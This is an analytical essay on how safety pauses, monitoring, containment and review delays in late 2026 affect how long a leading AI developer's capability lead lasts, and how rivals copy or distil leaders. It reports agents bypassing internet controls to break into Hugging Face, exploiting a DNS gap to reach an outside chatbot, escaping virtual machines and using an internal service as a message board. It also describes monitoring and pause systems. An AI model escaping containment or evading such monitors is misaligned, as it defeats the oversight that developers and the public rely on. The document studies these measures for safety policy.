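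If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. If OpenAI is right, *p* might stop rising well before models can do most research tasks.

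The acceleration may instead compound. Anthropic has said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She writes that a naive extrapolation would then put superintelligence less than a year away. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about AI that builds its own successors without people, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

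### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training for safety reasons, and it published enough information to estimate bounds on how much time it lost.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work.

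OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

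The next pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an agent training on search tasks found a gap in how its environment handled DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Instead of restarting the stopped run, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with more alignment training, 千龙网 reports.

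The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped on those days, it would have lost 0.8 months of its lead. The real loss could be larger, because the July restrictions also slowed work outside the pauses, the largest run waited longer than two weeks, and OpenAI threw away the abandoned run's progress. A more generous upper limit assumes that OpenAI made no progress between 20 July and 1 October. That would be a loss of 73 days, or 2.4 months, which would still leave 3.6 months of a six-month lead.

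The true figure is probably much lower, because researchers found other uses for the compute. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on it further. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

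OpenAI may have lost more than 2% of its progress that week. Experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less, and some of the work that moved may have been chosen because it could start quickly. The July restrictions had also already reduced the total. But pausing one model clearly stops much less than all of a company's research.

If OpenAI kept pausing for 25 days out of every 73, and all progress stopped during each pause, the growth penalty would be 34% and a six-month lead would last about a year and a half. With 25 days of pauses a year, the penalty would be 7% and the lead would last more than seven years. OpenAI has not ruled out pausing again.

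A pause also shortens a developer's lead only over rivals that don't pause. Anthropic slowed some of its training that same summer, so OpenAI lost less ground to Anthropic than to a developer that didn't slow down.

### Costs that continue after a pause

OpenAI now trains its leading models without any connection to the internet. Most of the work of rebuilding its research systems for this only had to be done once, but some will recur. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A stronger model will presumably find others, so engineers will have to strengthen the barriers again. Models that practise searching on an offline copy of the web might also learn less than models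 that use the real one. OpenAI has published no figure for either effect. If containment made all of OpenAI's research 5% slower, a six-month lead would last ten years.

The amount of compute that monitoring needs is better known. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity for every token and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, although the figure varies widely between workloads. As an upper limit, suppose all research compute is monitored inference. With the same chips, a developer then has 17% less compute for research itself. If its compute doubles every six months however much it devotes to safety, as in Gan's model, this is a one-time delay of at most 1.6 months. If compute doesn't grow, and research speed rises with its square root, the growth penalty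 is about 9% and a six-month lead lasts almost six years.

That overhead may fall, as it did for Anthropic's safety classifiers, but perhaps not by as much, because detecting an agent that is trying to hide its actions is harder than detecting a question about weapons.

OpenAI's teams are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is a false positive. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The system takes almost no research time unless someone uses it by mistake. One false alarm a week that halted a run for three hours would slow that run by 1.8%.

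Of the recurring safety measures, reviews are the most likely to slow research on the next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move to wider use, 日本時事新聞 reports. The review before external deployment mainly delays customers, but the review before internal deployment delays staff from using the new model for their ordinary work, including work on its successor.

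If that review takes *d* months and researchers use the previous version until it ends, they always work with a model about *d* months out of date. With a four-month doubling time, a one-month wait is equivalent to making the models that do research 16% weaker. The growth penalty then ranges from 5.6% if *p* is one third to 16% if *p* is 1. These figures probably overstate the effect at OpenAI, where researchers can use a new model inside a contained environment before the review.

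OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. The run has to wait if the evidence depends on the results of the previous stage, but not if the team can write the documentation while that stage is still running.

| OpenAI measure | Kind of cost | Rough upper limit on the lead lost |
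|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | One-time | 0.5 months |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | One-time | 0.4 months, plus work lost in the abandoned run |
| All disruption from 20 July to 1 October, including both pauses | One-time | 2.4 months |
| Monitoring, if compute keeps doubling every six months | Recurring, with a limited total | 1.6 months |
| Monitoring, if compute does not grow | Recurring | 0.09 months every month |
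| Containment, if it slows all research by 5% | Recurring | 0.05 months every month |
| A one-month review before staff use each model | Recurring | 0.16 months every month |

The pauses made headlines, but if research depended on models that heavily, a review of this length would within about 15 months have reduced the lead by more than all of the summer's disruption did.

### Safety work can speed up too

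Developers can shorten these delays. By the time Leike wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI had cut its alignment process from about nine months to three. If researchers had to wait nine months for each new model today, the growth penalty would be 41%, assuming a four-month doubling time and *p* at one third. A three-month wait would reduce the penalty to 16%, and a six-month lead would last a little over three years instead of 15 months. However, Leike expected the methods that shortened the process to stop working on more capable models.

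AI could shorten the newer kinds of safety work as well. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and it moved safety and alignment research into its new secure environments before other work. As Cotton-Barratt argued, much depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Suppose a developer stops for one month of safety work after every five months of capability research, a growth penalty of 17%. If AI doubles the speed of both, the penalty stays at 17%. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and triples the speed of safety work, the penalty falls to 12%. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but safety work still takes a month because it depends on people, the penalty rises to 29%.

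A developer that skips safety measures still faces some delays. OpenAI's agents used an internal service for managing software packages as a message board, and it became unstable and stopped on 4 July. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. An unrestrained latecomer with equally capable agents would risk similar breakdowns, and might take longer to find the cause if it had no monitoring. Containment and monitoring therefore save some research time, which offsets part of the time they take. How much they save depends on how often agents' misbehavior disrupts research, and OpenAI has published one clear case.

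### How competition changes the split

A developer also chooses how much to give up for safety, and its choice depends on its rivals. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which competing developers split their spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, while spending on performance helps a developer compete. Safety can become more expensive as performance rises.

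When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only if an equal increase in spending on safety and performance raises safety faster than performance. If more advanced systems need a larger share of compute for safety, cheaper compute makes the developers less safe, and making compute more expensive would probably make them safer.

Developers tend to be safest when one of them is far ahead, because the leader feels little pressure to cut corners. They are less safe when evenly matched, and a small lead can be worse still, because those behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. Helping a cautious developer can backfire if it pushes a rival into taking more risks, although it usually helps if the rival already thinks disaster is almost impossible. According to the summary, rewards with conditions, such as cheaper compute for developers that pass a safety audit, are probably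 better than general subsidies.

The model treats the tax as money that could have gone into performance. If better performance also speeds up later research, choosing safety now weakens the leader's position in the next round too. A leader whose safety measures slow its growth could start far enough ahead to be careful, then slowly lose its lead until the gap is small enough to tempt its rival into taking more risks.

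A rule that slowed every developer equally would avoid this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit is a growth penalty by design, but it lets a rival catch up only if the rival can ignore it. Amodei also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

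## How long capability leads last and how long they need to last

Without a speed limit that binds every developer, much depends on the size of the lead and how much the rival can learn from the leader. The earlier calculations mostly assumed a six-month lead and a rival that learns nothing from the leader.

### Leads in late 2026

Leads among the best American developers are short. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of nine tests, with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Google had both passed Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. But Anthropic already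 had a better model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported nine days later that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. A leader only three weeks ahead of its closest rival would lose that lead in seven months if it accepted a 10% growth penalty and the rival accepted none.

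The gap to open-weight models is larger. In the October results the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models that people could download scored 32. On the previous version of the index the gap was three points. Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests, and 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, so developers can't easily train their models to do well on it.

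Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026 is generous to them, because it counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, Epoch AI puts the average lag at six months. Epoch AI also reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the same index since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap represents about seven months of progress.

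Even these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

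Other reports give the gap as a small percentage. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, although American private investment in AI was 23 times as large. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. A gap of 3% can't be a record low after one of 2.7%, so the two reports presumably used different measures. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on that measure rise.

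| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
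| Open-weight and closed models, Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | October 2026 | 12 points, or 26 for released weights |

Six months is a fair assumption for a leading American company's lead over Chinese or open-weight developers, but it is far too long for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Today's lead and the lead that matters

Today's lag is only a rough guide to how far ahead the leader will be when the lead matters, for example when AI becomes able to run AI research without people.

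Trackers can only measure gaps that have already closed. For example, *How far behind are open models?* puts OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which matched several of its scores in January 2025. The average excludes scores that no open model has reached. If closed models have just made an advance that is unusually hard to copy, the measured lag will stay short until an open model copies it.

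This may be happening in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But the models GLM-5.2 matched came before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match these newer ones.

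The leader may also pull further ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. American companies are building very large data centres, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. According to the essay, the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. After that, Chinese chip production could catch up, and Chinese companies may also smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

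Such a change can matter as much as the alignment tax. If more chips add a tenth of a month to the lead every month, they cancel out a 10% growth penalty. If the rival gains chips faster and this shortens the lead by a tenth of a month every month, the leader loses a fifth of a month every month once the penalty is included, and a six-month lead lasts 30 months instead of 60. The rule that a leader can accept a growth penalty of up to *T*/(*T* + *R*) leaves out these changes.

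The same lead in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a leader six months ahead would be eight times as capable as its rival instead of 2.8 times.

### How followers copy leaders

Followers can reproduce a leader's methods, hire its researchers or train on its models' answers.

Published research helps rivals catch up, but even when a leader is secretive, rivals can learn from its new products that an idea works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited.

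Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, but they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so they can attract researchers as well as lose them. Leaders also read the papers and study the models that followers publish. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that followers gain enough from copying methods to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

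Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only a developer that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. The follower asks the stronger model questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it does not have to discover everything the stronger model learned. It may not need many answers. About four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

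Distillation loses some of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. Developers probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well in many settings. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

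The American government treats distillation as a security problem. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

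People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at what it does and has worked on its line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credits Chinese developers with world-class researchers and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong model into a nearly leading one.

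That middle position fits the technical evidence best, since a follower needs a good model and plenty of compute before distillation can bring it close to the leader. It also means that leaders can slow their followers somewhat by watching for customers who are collecting training data, or by keeping their best models in-house for longer. Both measures give rivals less to learn from. Keeping models in-house is also a common safety measure, so some caution about releasing models may protect a lead, though it reduces sales.

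A follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. To pull ahead, it needs better ideas, more compute or a faster pace of its own. But copying can bring it close enough that a small advantage in any of these would put it ahead.

### What copying does to a lead

A simple model shows how much copying changes the earlier results. Let *L* be the lead in months of the rival's own work. Suppose the rival closes a share *m* of the gap each month by copying, and that the leader also has a growth penalty of θ. The lead then changes at the rate

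d*L*/d*t* = −θ − *mL*.

If the lead starts at *T* months, it follows

*L*(*t*) = (*T* + θ/*m*)e^(−*mt*) − θ/*m*,

and reaches zero after

ln(1 + *mT*/θ)/*m* months.

If the leader has no growth penalty, copying shrinks its lead but never eliminates it. If copying closes 10% of the gap each month, a six-month lead falls to 1.8 months after a year. If the leader also has a 10% growth penalty, the rival catches up after about 19 months, compared with 60 months without copying.

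After that, the leader has become the follower and can copy in turn. If it copies equally well, the gap stops growing at θ/*m* months, where its gain from copying equals its loss from the penalty. In this example, it settles one month behind.

| Growth penalty | Rival draws level without copying | With 5% of the gap copied each month | With 10% | With 20% | Where the former leader settles at 10% |
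|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month 600 | Month 69 | Month 41 | Month 24 | 0.1 months behind |
| 10% | Month 60 | Month 28 | Month 19 | Month 13 | 1 month behind |
| 30% | Month 20 | Month 14 | Month 11 | Month 8 | 3 months behind |

Copying matters most when the growth penalty is small. With a 1% penalty, copying at 10% a month ends the lead in under three and a half years instead of 50. The former leader then stays about three days behind, which would hardly matter in most contests.

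The copying rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one. The model also assumes that the rival can use what it learns immediately. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new AI model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version. If copying works only on the part of the gap beyond three months, the rival needs 44 months to catch up, because it has to close the last three months through its faster growth alone. But the same delay then applies to the former leader, which settles four months behind instead of one.

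A restrained former leader might also be worse at copying. It may refuse to distil a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it, or the new leader may publish nothing and sell no access to its model. If the former leader can't copy at all, it falls another tenth of a month behind every month.

### Why leads have lasted despite copying

American models have stayed ahead since 2023, which may seem odd if copying shrinks leads this quickly. Followers may copy very little, or the leaders may do enough new work to offset what followers gain by copying.

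Suppose the leader has more chips and advances 60% faster than its rival would without copying, while the rival copies 10% of the gap each month. The lead settles at six months of the rival's unaided progress, because copying 10% of that gives the rival the extra 0.6 months of progress it needs each month to keep up. The measured lag would be 3.8 months, because the leader makes that much progress in 3.8 months. This is close to the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open models.

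In this version, a 10% growth penalty lowers the leader's speed advantage from 60% to 44%, and the lead slowly shrinks from 6 months to 4.4 and stays there. The rival overtakes only if the penalty is above 37.5%. The lead recovers almost fully from a one-time loss, because a smaller lead leaves the rival less to copy. If a pause cuts the lead from 6 months to 4, it is back to 5 months after seven months and 5.8 after two years.

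So the same measured lag could belong to a leader that would fall behind under a 10% penalty or to one that could sustain it indefinitely. To tell which it is, a developer has to know why it is ahead. A company that leads mainly because it has ten times as much compute as its rivals can probably stay ahead under a growth penalty that would eliminate the lead of one that merely started earlier. But its compute advantage would have to last, because chips give a leader little protection against a rival that has just as many.

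### Reasons a lead may not have to last

Suppose the leader does eventually fall behind. It may not need its lead by then, if it has used the time well.

The leader's first option is to build defences. AISI describes the gap in cyber ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before anyone can download a similar one. How long the lead needs to last depends on how quickly flaws are found and fixed. Four to seven months is enough if defenders can find and fix the important flaws in three months, but far too short if hospitals and power stations take two years to install the fixes.

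The second option is an agreement in which the leader offers a rival access to its technology, or a promise not to exploit its advantage, in return for limits on both sides. The leader has more bargaining power while it is clearly ahead, and copying shortens that period. With a 10% growth penalty, half of a six-month lead is gone after 30 months if the rival doesn't copy, but after less than six months if the rival closes 10% of the gap each month by copying.

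A rival that takes the lead also doesn't automatically gain power over everyone else, because the capability it needs to overpower them rises as they advance. An AI that could have broken into most computer systems in 2026 might achieve little in 2030 if everyone defends themselves with that year's AI.

Suppose a latecomer must be twice as capable as the restrained developer to overpower it, and capability doubles every four months. With a 10% growth penalty and no copying, the latecomer catches up after five years and is twice as capable after eight years and four months. A tenfold advantage would take about 16 years. If the restrained developer can copy 10% of the gap each month, the latecomer never gets more than 19% ahead. Copying therefore ends a lead sooner, but in this example it also keeps the latecomer from becoming capable enough to overpower the restrained developer.

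This argument is weakest if AI research speeds up sharply, because a one-month gap could then mean a huge difference in capability. It also depends on the assumption that the two sides need roughly equal capability to hold each other off.

### Reasons a temporary lead may not be enough

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputes both the idea that a leader would use its time well and the assumption that defence is about as easy as attack. He argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that people who have friendly AI may not use it forcefully enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can.)

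The developers most likely to make their AI safe are also likely to obey the law, consult governments and avoid frightening the public. But to stop every reckless project, someone might have to shut down data centres in other countries or monitor everyone who owns enough chips to run one. A careful company would not do that on its own authority, and an AI that defers to the company's staff would not do it for them. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. It fails if they are unwilling to do the same things.

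Byrnes also argues that attack may be easier than defence. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect billions of people, many of whom may refuse protection. If so, a latecomer might do terrible harm while still less capable than the leader.

A small example already exists in computer security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had found the flaws first, but publishing the fixes showed attackers where to look. The closed models' lead in cyber ability did not protect users who were still waiting for the update.

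The example suggests that defenders need institutions that act quickly as well as better AI, and institutions are much harder to speed up. It does not show that attackers win in general. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, and a flaw repaired on every computer is gone for good.

Defences also become outdated. If each new generation of AI brings new kinds of attack, defenders need time to prepare before every generation becomes widely available, not just the first. The leader, or at least some developer willing to help the defenders, then has to be ahead each time. A permanent four-month lead would be more useful than a one-year lead that the leader loses for good.

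Whether a lead has to last therefore depends largely on how much the leader could finish while ahead. If it could secure most important systems in a year, or get its main rivals to accept limits, a growth penalty that ends its lead in five years would not be a serious problem. If Byrnes is right, a leader could stay ahead for many years and still not be safe, because it would never take the steps that would make its lead unnecessary.

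### How shared limits would change the race

Developers could also agree to slow down together. If every developer accepts a 20% growth penalty, a leader that is six months of work ahead keeps that lead, and the follower needs seven and a half months to cover the distance at the slower pace. Nobody gains on a rival by being less careful, so the size of the growth penalty no longer determines who wins.

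OpenAI has proposed limiting the level of AI capability instead of its growth. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on how much smarter than people their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as people become more confident in safety techniques and as human abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

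The effect of such a limit on a lead depends on how the limit rises. Suppose each company has to show that its own safeguards work, which takes three months. A leader that reaches the limit six months before its rival keeps its six-month lead, because both wait three months. But if the limit rises for everyone on the same day, nine months after the leader reached it, the rival arrives in time and both start again level. Faisal describes a rule of the first kind, in which companies prove their safeguards before they cross each threshold. A cautious leader would have more reason to sign that than a rule that regularly wiped out its lead, although the second kind might do more to calm the race.

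Either rule limits only the companies that follow it. If all the leading companies stop at a limit, a developer who is seven months behind and has not signed the agreement reaches the same level in seven months, or in a little over five if it also closes 10% of the remaining gap each month by copying. The companies can therefore wait no longer than their lead over the best developer who has not signed. Present leads allow a few months of testing but not years of research, unless Chinese developers join the agreement or governments restrict those developers' access to chips.

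The companies would also have to agree on how to measure capability. A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Models have generally become more capable as their perplexity has fallen.

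Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies on the problem, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. A company could also easily game it, for example by leaving certain kinds of text out of its training data so that its model predicted the test passages badly but still did its other work well.

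Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable. If researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research are right that reinforcement learning is the main reason models try to please the grader instead of doing the job, the limit could encourage the training that most needs oversight.

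Benchmarks would cover more of what models can do, but they must be replaced often, and each replacement changes the result, as the October update of the Intelligence Index did. If a limit were set in points on such an index, an update could put a company over the limit even though its model hadn't changed.
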